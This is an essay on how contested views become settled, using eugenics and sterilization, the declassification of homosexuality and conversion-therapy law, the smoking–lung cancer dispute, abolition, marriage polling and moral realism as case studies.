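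Nazi Germany's sterilization law took effect in 1934. According to *Modern Tendencies in Eugenics*, an essay by the British psychiatrist Eliot Slater, it covered common forms of insanity, severe alcoholism, hereditary physical defects and anything beyond mild intellectual disability. The Nazis went on to murder many disabled people, and after the war few politicians elsewhere wanted to defend anything called eugenics.

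But the Nazi example affected scientists more slowly and less completely than many accounts suggest. In 1934 a member of the Genetical Society, alarmed by Nazi claims about Jewish "blood", proposed that its committee comment publicly on questions of heredity, and the motion lost by ten votes to five. In 1948 Fisher wrote a reference for a German geneticist with Nazi ties, maintaining that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German population. The Nazi example also can't explain why Parliament rejected sterilization in 1931, since Hitler took power only in 1933.

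Many critics of the old eugenics movement wanted to reform eugenics rather than abolish it, and the "Geneticists' Manifesto" of 1939 did less to end it than its reputation suggests. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) note in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that the manifesto's 23 signatories included Haldane and Muller, and that it began by asking how to improve the world's population genetically. The signatories thought that within a fairly small number of generations the average person could nearly match the most gifted people alive. They differed from older eugenicists mainly in insisting that society first make economic conditions more equal.

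In 1950 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, stated that there was no scientific basis for believing that races differ in intelligence and character, according to an article quoted in *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020). Fisher objected to the version that UNESCO published in 1952 and insisted that human groups differ in their innate mental capacities. These statements weakened the racial branch of eugenics but had little bearing on the sterilization of disabled people, whatever their race.

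Sterilization continued for decades after geneticists had rejected the theory behind it. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sterilization of repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers, but it has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*. The Canadian province of Alberta kept its sterilization law until 1972, and Sweden replaced its own in the mid-1970s. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, whose mother could not read the consent form. The lawsuit that followed helped produce much stricter federal rules on consent.

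Genetics therefore seems to explain why experts gave up the simple theory of inheritance and why funders lost interest in the research. It does not explain why compulsory sterilization ended, because the practice lasted more than thirty years longer. The Nazi example made coercion harder to defend, but compulsory sterilization ended mainly because of patients' rights and civil-rights campaigns and the laws they won.

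### What kind of consensus was it?

For about a decade, the empirical claim was close to a consensus among geneticists. Aylward and McGuire write that almost all of them assumed in 1917 that mental deficiency was hereditary and recessive. But other people were also competent to judge, and if they are counted, the claim was always contested. Pearson's statisticians had attacked the evidence in 1913, Boas had attacked the reasoning in 1916, and the doctors who ran institutions could see that most of their patients' parents were not disabled. Geneticists eventually rejected the claim of simple inheritance, but genes do affect intelligence and the risk of many psychiatric disorders, much as Morgan suspected.

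The agreement on policy was mainly among institutions. The Supreme Court, the Carnegie Institution and many state governments treated eugenics as established, which made it look more secure than the research justified. Britain had no comparable agreement, and the sterilization bill there lost by a wide margin. Western societies had no moral consensus either, since the Catholic Church opposed compulsory sterilization at the height of the movement. The moral question is much closer to settled now, against eugenics.

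Eugenics is therefore a better example of how confident institutions can become when specialists keep their doubts private than of scientists agreeing on a well-tested claim that later proved false.

### Apologies and embryos

Scientific bodies have recently begun to examine their part in this history. In 2023 the American Society of Human Genetics published an account of the harms that research in its field had caused, and apologised. The Society for the Study of Evolution, Fisher's Cambridge college and Rothamsted Research, where he developed many of his statistical methods, have removed his name from awards or buildings. Bodmer and colleagues argued that Fisher's eugenic views do not outweigh his contributions to science, and proposed learning from his history instead of dishonouring him. The controversy over their article led the Genetics Society, formerly the Genetical Society, to ask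 independent historians to examine its past. Aylward and colleagues conclude that the society now has a responsibility to oppose hateful misuse of genetics, which it declined to do in 1934.

The word "eugenics" has also returned in a dispute over embryo selection. Parents using IVF can pay companies to estimate each embryo's risk of common diseases, and some companies also predict intelligence. Defenders consider this the opposite of eugenics because parents choose freely, without state coercion. Critics reply that it shares an aim with past eugenics campaigns, which *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* describes as efforts to prevent the births of people whom we would now call disabled. They worry that selection could make life harder for disabled people even if every choice is free. They also doubt that the predictions are accurate enough to be of much use, especially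 for intelligence.

Coercion makes an important moral difference, but a voluntary practice may still count as eugenics. Galton defined eugenics broadly enough to include anything that gave supposedly better stock an advantage. Britain's Eugenics Society campaigned for voluntary sterilization, and after its defeat in 1931 it argued that poor people deserved the same access to the operation as the rich.

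## Why did psychiatry stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder?

In December 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) voted to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. Critics have complained ever since that the APA decided a scientific question on political grounds. Like eugenics, the old diagnosis combined a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim was that gay people are psychologically disturbed, and research had undermined it well before 1973. But psychiatrists also had to decide what makes a condition a disorder, and they took up that question only after gay activists disrupted their meetings.

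### The diagnosis and the evidence for it

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists the conditions psychiatrists recognise. The first edition (1952) classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) as a "sexual deviation". In *Out of DSM*, Drescher (2015) attributes the listing to the influence of psychoanalysts on American psychiatry.

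Sigmund Freud, who founded psychoanalysis, did not consider homosexuality an illness. He attributed it to arrested sexual development and doubted that treatment could do much to change it. After his death in 1939, most analysts instead followed Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that gay men avoided women out of fear.

A group of analysts led by Irving Bieber set out to support this view with data. In *Homosexuality* (Bieber, 1962), they compared 106 gay men with 100 heterosexual men, all in psychoanalysis. Most of the gay men had an unusually close mother and a detached or hostile father, and about two-thirds had a mother who openly preferred her son to her husband. Bieber concluded that a man with a warm, supportive father could not become gay. He also reported that about a quarter of the gay patients had become heterosexual during treatment.

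### Why patients were the wrong sample

People usually enter psychoanalysis because something is troubling them. An analyst who meets gay men only as patients will therefore see a lot of distress, even if it is uncommon among gay men in general. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 gay men are seriously disturbed. If half of those 100 see an analyst, and 2% of the other 900 do, analysts will see 50 disturbed men and 18 others. About 74% of their gay patients will be disturbed, compared with 10% of all gay men in this example.

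Bieber's comparison group improved on the usual case reports, but it could show only how gay patients differed from heterosexual patients. Herek (2012), in *Facts About Homosexuality and Mental Health*, adds that analysts already knew which of their patients were gay, so their expectations could bias their observations. Researchers also tended to treat any difference in childhood as a sign of illness, although having a distant father is not a symptom, and some fathers may have grown distant because their sons seemed unmasculine.

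The analysts had also assumed much of what they concluded. Bieber acknowledged that all psychoanalytic theories assume adult homosexuality is pathological, and his own book took for granted that heterosexuality is "the biologic norm".

### Kinsey and Hooker

The zoologist Alfred Kinsey surveyed thousands of Americans who were not psychiatric patients. In 1948 he reported that 37% of men had had some homosexual experience since puberty, and that 4% had been exclusively homosexual since adolescence. His best-known figure was that 10% had been more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years. His sample was not random, so his percentages may not hold for the whole population, and Drescher puts the modern estimate at 1 to 4%. Even so, the surveys made it hard for psychiatrists to keep believing that homosexuality was extremely rare. Bieber replied that common conditions can still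 be illnesses, since most New Yorkers catch colds. He was right about that, so the surveys could not show whether gay men were ill.

Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested that question more directly. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), she recruited 30 gay men with the help of the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education. She excluded anyone in therapy and five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed.

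All 60 men took the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Many clinicians thought it was the best way to assess personality, and some used it to diagnose homosexuality. Two Rorschach experts rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted) without knowing which men were gay.

| | Gay men rated average or better | Heterosexual men rated average or better |
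|---|---|---|
| First expert | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Second expert | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The experts then tried to pick out the gay man in each matched pair of records. One got 17 of the 30 pairs right and the other got 18. Guessing would give 15 on average, and 18 or more about 18% of the time. A third expert rated the men on tests that asked them to make up stories about pictures. Most of the gay men revealed that they were gay in at least one story, so this rating was not really blind, but it too showed no significant difference.

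Hooker was cautious about these results. The two Rorschach experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, and nobody could be sure that the test measured adjustment. Because she had excluded the most disturbed men, she also could not show that gay men were as healthy on average as other men.

But psychiatrists had made a stronger claim. A professional group had recently called persistent adult homosexuality "a symptom of a severe emotional disorder", with no exceptions. To refute this, Hooker wrote, "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative." Both experts had rated 14 of the 30 gay men better than average. One of the 14 had two master's degrees and had taught in a college for years. His career ended after the police caught him with another man in what they considered suspicious circumstances.

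Bieber thought Hooker's tests, or the usual ways of interpreting them, must be inadequate, because her result contradicted his. The Rorschach may well have been a poor test, but Bieber's evidence came from analysts who knew which men were gay and already believed homosexuality was an illness. Later researchers reached Hooker's conclusion with better tests. Herek describes a 1971 study that used objectively scored personality tests to compare lesbian and heterosexual women, and a 1982 review that found that gay and heterosexual groups consistently scored within the normal range.

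### From protest to referendum

American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until gay activists confronted them with it. After the 1969 Stonewall riots in New York, activists who blamed psychiatry for much of the stigma against gay people disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. *The weight of harm* reports that in 1970 they interrupted a talk on aversive conditioning, a treatment that tries to suppress desires by pairing them with something unpleasant.

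The APA responded by giving activists a place on the programme. In 1971 Barbara Gittings and Frank Kameny, an astronomer the government had fired for being gay, told psychiatrists how the diagnosis harmed people. They returned in 1972 with "Dr. H. Anonymous", who wore a rubber Halloween mask and said he was a homosexual and a psychiatrist. He was John Fryer, who did not reveal his identity for another 22 years. *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (Psychiatric News, 2019) reports that he had been forced out of his training at the University of Pennsylvania for being gay.

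Robert Spitzer, a Columbia University psychiatrist, chaired the APA subcommittee that considered the diagnosis. He looked for what the conditions in the manual had in common. In *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), published by the APA, he proposed that a psychiatric disorder must either regularly cause distress or regularly come with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. Psychiatrists could still call it a disorder if they counted a failure to function heterosexually as an impairment, but Spitzer pointed out that similar reasoning would make celibacy and vegetarianism disorders too.

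Spitzer wrote that activists would be wrong to say psychiatry now considered homosexuality as "normal" as heterosexuality, and he still believed treatment could change the orientation of many people who wanted to change. The APA's assembly approved the proposal in November 1973, and the board did so in December. The board also adopted a *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973), which condemned discrimination against gay people in jobs and housing.

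About 200 psychiatrists petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974) reported that 5,854 members supported the board, 3,810 opposed it and 367 abstained. The usual figure of 58% in favour counts the abstentions, and without them it is 61%. About half of the roughly 20,000 members did not vote. The old view had eroded by 1974, but the vote was too divided to show a new consensus.

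### What replaced the diagnosis

The revised manual replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for gay people who were troubled by their orientation or wanted to change it. In 1980 the third edition replaced this with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", for people who wanted heterosexual relationships but lacked heterosexual desire, and were persistently distressed by their attraction to their own sex. Drescher observes that the 1973 category legitimised treatments meant to make gay people heterosexual, and presumably helped therapists get insurers to pay for them.

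Critics of ego-dystonic homosexuality, a diagnosis for gay people distressed by their orientation, asked whether psychiatrists should also diagnose short people who were unhappy about their height. They also pointed out that many gay people go through a period of distress because they grew up among people who disapprove of them. The APA dropped the diagnosis in 1987, leaving only a passing reference to marked distress about one's sexual orientation, so 1987 is a better date than 1973 for the reversal in American psychiatry. In 1990 the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its International Classification of Diseases, though it kept a category for distress about sexual orientation until the edition adopted in 2019.

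### Did politics decide the question?

The critics have a real case. Drescher, who supports the change, calls gay activism its most significant catalyst. Hooker's study was already 16 years old in 1973, so new evidence does not explain the timing. Drescher draws on Ronald Bayer's 1981 history, *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry*, which describes pressure from outside the APA and from younger leaders within it who wanted the profession to pay more attention to social issues. Spitzer's own paper gave one political reason for the change, that it would remove an excuse for denying gay people their civil rights.

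The APA also applied Spitzer's definition selectively. He had conceded that mild forms of some other sexual deviations, such as voyeurism, might not meet the definition either. The APA still kept voyeurism and fetishism in the revised manual, but acknowledged in a footnote that the manual's general description of sexual deviations no longer fit the new thinking.

The complaint that "science cannot be decided by a vote" is weaker, because the psychiatrists who wanted to keep the diagnosis had asked for the referendum. Drescher also argues that members voted only on whether to support the board's decision, not on the diagnosis itself. That distinction seems minor, since a defeat for the board would presumably have restored the diagnosis. His comparison with the astronomers who voted on Pluto is better. A profession can reasonably vote on how to classify something, as long as it doesn't treat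 the vote as evidence about the facts.

Defenders of the change reply that the original listing was a value judgement too. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing did much to spread the idea of homosexuality as a disease in the 1880s. He also considered masturbation pathological because it could not produce children. Critics of psychiatry in the 1970s often cited "drapetomania", a supposed nineteenth-century illness that made slaves run away. Spitzer eventually argued, in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), that the disagreement came down to "a value judgment about heterosexuality".

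The defenders of the change have the better argument. Psychiatrists had claimed that gay people were always disturbed, and the evidence for that claim had failed before protesters disrupted any meetings. Politics explains why psychiatrists finally looked at the research, but not what the research showed. No experiment could prove that distress and impairment are the right tests for a disorder. But psychiatrists who wanted to keep the diagnosis needed another definition that did not assume everyone ought to be heterosexual, and Bieber had not supplied one.

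### Can therapy change sexual orientation?

Conversion therapy is treatment that aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Bieber's patients were among the best-known evidence that it could work, but Drescher notes that nobody ever meaningfully verified the analysts' claims of cures.

Spitzer reopened the question in 2003 by publishing a study based on telephone interviews with 200 people who said they had changed from homosexual to heterosexual for at least five years. He concluded that some highly motivated people could change. But he had selected people who reported success, so the study could not show how often therapy fails, and he had no evidence of change beyond their own accounts. When Spitzer presented his findings to the APA, Drescher told Psychiatric News that nobody doubted that some people could change their sexual behaviour, but that the harder problem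 was distinguishing them from people who cannot change and whom the treatment often harms.

In 2012 Spitzer withdrew his conclusion, because he had no way of knowing whether the reports were true, and apologised to gay people.

### What is settled now

Psychiatrists now treat it as settled that homosexuality is not a disorder. Gay people do appear to have a somewhat higher risk of depression and anxiety. *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a review of the field, links this to discrimination and their minority status. There is less agreement about whether homosexuality is morally acceptable. Many countries have repealed their sodomy laws and some have legalised same-sex marriage, but other societies still condemn homosexuality.

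Conversion therapy is still contested in American courts. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* in favour of Kaley Chiles, a Christian counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that lower courts had upheld the ban as a regulation of professional conduct. The Supreme Court held that, when applied to talk therapy, the ban restricts speech based on viewpoint and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state may not "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling could weaken states' authority over medical care.

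Technically, the justices decided only that a judge should have blocked enforcement against Chiles while her lawsuit continued, as Gay City News' *Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors probably violates First Amendment* (2026) explains. They did not endorse conversion therapy or reopen the question of whether homosexuality is a disorder. The ruling concerns licensed therapists who use only talk, according to Skinner-Thompson's *The Court's Conversion Therapy Decision Endangers LGBTQ+ Youth* (2026). But CHLPI's *This is Not Medical Advice* (2026) warns that the ruling makes it much harder for states to restrict any talk therapy that departs from medical consensus.

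The effects have already spread beyond Colorado. Michigan agreed in July to stop enforcing its own ban (Pluta, 2026, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*), and other states have begun to rewrite their laws (Ex-Gay Watch, 2026, *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar*). In a lawsuit over Washington State's ban, Sullins (2026) argued in an expert declaration that researchers who find harm blame the therapy for problems patients already had and leave out people who no longer identify as gay. Both points are fair to raise about a survey, but neither shows that the therapy works. To find that out, researchers would have to follow everyone who starts it, including those who give up.

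## How do contested views become settled?

In 1950 very few doctors or scientists accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1964 an official American committee had reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does. Scientists settled the question with evidence from several kinds of study. American approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. This was strictly a reversal, since nearly everyone held the opposite view in 1958, but Americans disagreed about it for decades in between. It is harder to say what settled the marriage question, or whether the agreement shows that the new view is right.

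### Two studies of smoking

Deaths that doctors in England and Wales attributed to lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise, and the other suspected causes were car fumes, dust from tarred roads, and tobacco. German researchers had linked the disease to smoking in 1939 and 1943, but scientists writing in English rarely cited their work until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. The British cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway also pointed to cigarettes. *Medicine and the Public* explains that his work had little influence because few people then accepted statistical correlation as a legitimate explanation.

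Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, planned a much larger study. Their 1950 paper, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases.

| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
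| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

For a rare disease, the ratio of the odds of smoking in the two groups is roughly how many times likelier smokers are to get the disease. For the men:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

This estimate is very rough, because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer.

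The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at 209 patients who the interviewers had wrongly believed had lung cancer. Those patients reported smoking about as much as other patients without the disease. The cancer could not have caused the smoking, since the patients had started smoking long before they fell ill. Doll and Hill could not think of anything that would cause both, and concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer.

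Doll later told Cancer World (2017) that practically nobody believed them. They saw no point in repeating the study, so in 1951 they began a different kind, asking British doctors about their smoking and then tracking who died. Within two and a half years, lung cancer had killed 37 of the doctors, all of whom had smoked. The first report, in 1954, covered about 24,000 men aged 35 and over. Their yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.48 per 1,000 for light smokers and 1.14 for the heaviest. By 1956 there were enough deaths to estimate a rate for non-smokers too, which was 0.07 per 1,000. The rate for heavy smokers was 1.66, about 24 times as high.

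The second study was valuable because it avoided the main weaknesses of the first. The doctors had described their smoking habits before anyone knew who would get cancer, so faulty memories and biased interviewers could not explain the result. But if something else made people smoke and also get cancer, both studies would have found the same link.

### Fisher's hidden cause

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had argued for sterilization in the 1920s, thought genes might be the hidden cause. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he used data on German twins to argue that genes influence smoking. Among 51 pairs of identical twins, 24% had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of 31 non-identical pairs.

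A critic replied that identical twins probably copy each other. Fisher answered a few weeks later with data on identical twins, most of them female, including 27 pairs who had grown up apart (Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*). Only 4 of those pairs had different smoking habits, similar to 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together. This was a good answer to the critic, but it showed only that genes influence smoking. Fisher had no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer.

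He also pointed to an odd result in the 1950 study. About 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the smokers in the comparison group. Fisher wrote that anyone who believed cigarettes cause cancer should also believe that inhaling the smoke protects against it. He left out that the difference had disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed. It was still puzzling, though, that inhaling seemed to make no difference.

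Tobacco manufacturers were paying Fisher as a consultant. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but his objection still needed an answer.

### Cornfield's reply

The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered it in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some hidden factor X multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by *k*. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have X and *q* the share of non-smokers who have it. If the risk for someone without X is 1, then:

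average risk for smokers = 1 + *p*(*k* − 1)

average risk for non-smokers = 1 + *q*(*k* − 1)

ratio = [1 + *p*(*k* − 1)] ÷ [1 + *q*(*k* − 1)]

However large *k* is, this ratio cannot exceed *p* ÷ *q*. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had X, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. Even if every smoker had it, X would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 81 to produce the ninefold difference. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so X would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

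Nobody had found or suggested such a factor. Fisher's twin data didn't help him, because a modest genetic influence on smoking doesn't show that a cancer gene is nine times as common in smokers. According to the statistician Milo Schield, Fisher never replied.

The argument does not rule out such a factor. In a commentary that Schield quotes, Jan Vandenbroucke says that it only makes plausible candidates hard to find. The argument is also much weaker when the difference in risk is small, which is a constant problem in nutrition research. If people who eat a certain food have 1.2 times the usual risk of heart disease, a hidden cause could explain this by being only a little more common among them.

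The timing of the rise in lung cancer was also strong evidence against Fisher's genetic hypothesis, and *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that this evidence defeated it in the 1950s. Lung cancer had become common within a few decades, after smoking did, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Trends over time are weak evidence by themselves, as Doll and Hill had said in 1950, but these trends ruled out the main alternative explanation. The most direct test came in 1996, long after the argument was over. It compared identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer in the smokers.

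Cornfield's team dealt with other objections by working out what each one predicted. Joseph Berkson, another statistician, had suggested that the non-smokers who joined these studies were unusually healthy. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk over time, but it grew. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, thinks the team could not truly refute every objection. They showed instead that the evidence was much more likely if smoking caused cancer than if any of the rival explanations were true.

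### The 1964 report

The US Surgeon General asked ten scientists to assess the evidence on smoking. He chose people who had not taken a public position on the subject and let the tobacco industry veto candidates. According to the foreword of the resulting report, much new data had appeared since the Public Health Service's 1959 review (Public Health Service, 1964).

*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the committee's evidence. In 25 studies like Doll and Hill's first one, the combined odds ratio was 5.4, though results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. The seven studies that followed people over time agreed more closely. On average, smokers in these studies were 10.8 times as likely as nonsmokers to die of lung cancer, and even the lowest figure was 4.9.

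The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which had found no extra deaths among its heavy-smoking workforce. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the more limited evidence on women pointed the same way.

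One tobacco company was still disputing this in 2003. Cornfield's team had suspected that the industry was slowing acceptance, and wrote that people would already regard the same evidence as beyond dispute if it concerned a new product with no industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it.

### Watching a field stop dividing

In 2010 the sociologists Shwed and Bearman used their citation maps to see when scientists settle a question. When a field is split into camps, its papers mostly cite their own side. *Modularity* measures this as the share of citations that stay within a group, minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose that a field has two equal camps, so that half of all citations would stay within a camp by chance:

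deeply divided field, with 90% of citations inside a camp: 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

mostly united field, with 60% inside: 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

Shwed and Bearman tracked these divisions over time, allowing for the growth of each literature. They first tried the method on questions that scientists had already answered, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer, and found that the divisions became less important as consensus formed. They then applied it to two claims that people were still arguing about, that mobile phones cause cancer and that vaccines cause autism.

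"The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation" (Shwed and Bearman, 2010) describes three paths that research on a contested question can take. On a spiral path, scientists answer a question and move on to a harder one. On a cyclical path, they keep returning to much the same question. On a flat path, they never seriously disagreed, whatever the public thought.

Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that it generally rose between 1988 and 2008 in articles from two HIV/AIDS journals. Specialisation is a more likely explanation for this rise than growing disagreement about AIDS among HIV researchers. Modularity also fell sharply in the late 1990s, after the journals began labelling articles by discipline.

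Shwed and Bearman's method puts the consensus on human-caused global warming in the early 1990s, but surveys suggest that many scientists came round later. Two pairs of surveys asked similar groups similar questions years apart:

| Who answered | Claim | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of two American societies for weather and earth scientists | The evidence shows that humans are warming the climate | 41% (1991) | 74% (2007) |
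| Earth scientists | Human activity is a significant cause of rising temperatures | 82% (2009) | 91% (about ten years later) |

Specialists probably agreed before the wider profession did, since publishing climate scientists were already nearly unanimous in the 2009 survey. But even specialists were cautious in the early 1990s. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for the world's governments, expected that clearly detecting the effect of greenhouse gases would take at least another decade. In 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Perhaps climate scientists had agreed by the early 1990s that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but not yet that the warming had been detected. If so, the consensus that the citation method found was real but covered only the first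 claim.

### How slavery lost its defenders

In 1770 slavery was legal in every European empire in the Americas, and organised opposition hardly existed outside small religious groups such as the Quakers. In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society to end the slave trade. Two years later Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an autobiography that sold widely, and in 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament. By then, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had begun the revolt that created independent Haiti.

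Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833, after a large revolt in Jamaica, it voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire, paying £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil did so in 1888.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used Britain's abolition of slavery as a case study in a 2014 lecture on moral progress. She argues that powerful people are bad at judging practices they benefit from, and that thinking harder about moral principles does not fix this, because they apply the principles with the same biased judgement. Pressure from the people who suffer under the practice does help, she argues, because their petitions, testimony and revolts force the powerful to treat them as people with claims of their own. Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment, because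 defenders of slavery had predicted disaster if it ended, and after 1833 everyone could check that prediction against what happened.

Social movements also campaign for bad causes, as the eugenics movement did. Anderson's account offers a way to tell bad causes from good ones, since eugenicists made policy about people in institutions without listening to them. But it helps much less when both sides can point to victims, or when the victims cannot speak, as with farm animals.

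### Marriage

Gallup, the American polling company, has asked about marriage for long enough to show how opinion shifted. The figures are percentages of American adults.

| Year | Approve of marriage between Black and white people | Say the law should recognise same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4 | – |
| 1968 | 20 | – |
| 1996–97 | 64 | 27 |
| 2011 | 86 | 53 |
| 2021 | 94 | 70 |
| 2023 | – | 71 |
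| 2026 | – | 65 |

Approval of interracial marriage rose partly because older generations died, a common explanation for such changes, but also because many people changed their minds. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports approval by age. Americans aged 50 and over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among the youngest adults and lower among everyone else. If nobody had changed their mind, approval among the over-50s in 2021 could hardly have been above 64%. It was 91%, so at least roughly a quarter of them had changed their minds.

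The Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, but most Americans did not approve of it until 1997. Thirty years of seeing such marriages may have persuaded people, much as Anderson's experiment would suggest, though a poll can't show this. By contrast, most Americans already supported same-sex marriage when the Court legalised it nationwide in 2015.

Support for same-sex marriage has since slipped. The full results in Gallup (2026) put it at 71% in 2022 and 2023, then 69%, 68% and 65% over the next three years. The latest drop alone could be chance, because the survey's margin of error is four points. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. That drop is too large to be chance. Support stayed at 87% among Democrats and fell six points to 67% among independents.

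Interracial marriage is now about as settled as any moral question gets, while same-sex marriage was never settled and has become more contested. Younger adults are still much more supportive of same-sex marriage, at 78% of those under 35 compared with 52% of those 55 and over. Support could therefore rise again as younger generations replace older ones, but only if the young keep their views as they age.

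### Tests and testimony

The smoking dispute and the moral disputes ended in different ways. Doll and Hill could choose a study whose result would count against them if they were wrong, and their critics could say in advance what they expected to see. No study could test in this way whether it is wrong to own a person. The argument about smoking used data from lung cancer patients but didn't depend on anyone seeing things as the patients did, whereas Equiano's book mattered because it made readers take the point of view of an enslaved person.

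Still, the moral disputes involved many factual claims. Slave traders told Parliament that conditions on their ships were tolerable, and abolitionists collected evidence that they were not. The psychiatrists who changed the official diagnosis of homosexuality in 1973 also had studies to draw on, though activists had to make them consider that research. Evidence can refute a bad argument for a practice, but it can't show how much the people affected matter, and that was usually what the two sides really disagreed about.

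### Is moral agreement evidence of being right?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) summarises the realist philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that the long decline of slavery, torture and wars of conquest is a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. If moral beliefs were only local habits, it would be surprising for so many societies to change in the same direction.

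Sceptics reply that any society will see progress if it measures the past by its own values. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that people in a hundred years may condemn today's society but denies that there is one true frame of reference. Societies may also have converged on these views for reasons unrelated to truth, such as trade or military victories by the countries that held them.

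The sceptics are right that widespread agreement alone doesn't show that a view is correct. In 2021, 94% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, but in 1958 a similar share disapproved. If the agreement in 2021 were good evidence that approval is right, the agreement in 1958 would have been good evidence for the opposite.

How people came to agree is better evidence. The case for segregation relied on false claims about race, and most white Americans reached their view without having to listen to the people it harmed. The present view has survived decades of argument in which both sides could speak. Someone who doubts that moral truths exist can still accept that this is a better way to form an opinion. Even this kind of argument doesn't always move opinion in one direction, as the decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage shows.

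### What might later generations condemn?

If earlier societies were wrong about slavery without knowing it, present ones may also be making mistakes. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that they probably are. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He gives two arguments, both meant for moral realists.

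The first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members thought were right. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. People today are in much the same position, so they probably have serious blind spots too.

One objection is that if societies have been improving, the record of past ones exaggerates the danger now. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first. This is a persuasive reason to think that societies still have mistakes to correct, but a less persuasive reason to expect a catastrophe as bad as slavery, because a society can correct its worst mistakes and still be wrong about many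 things.

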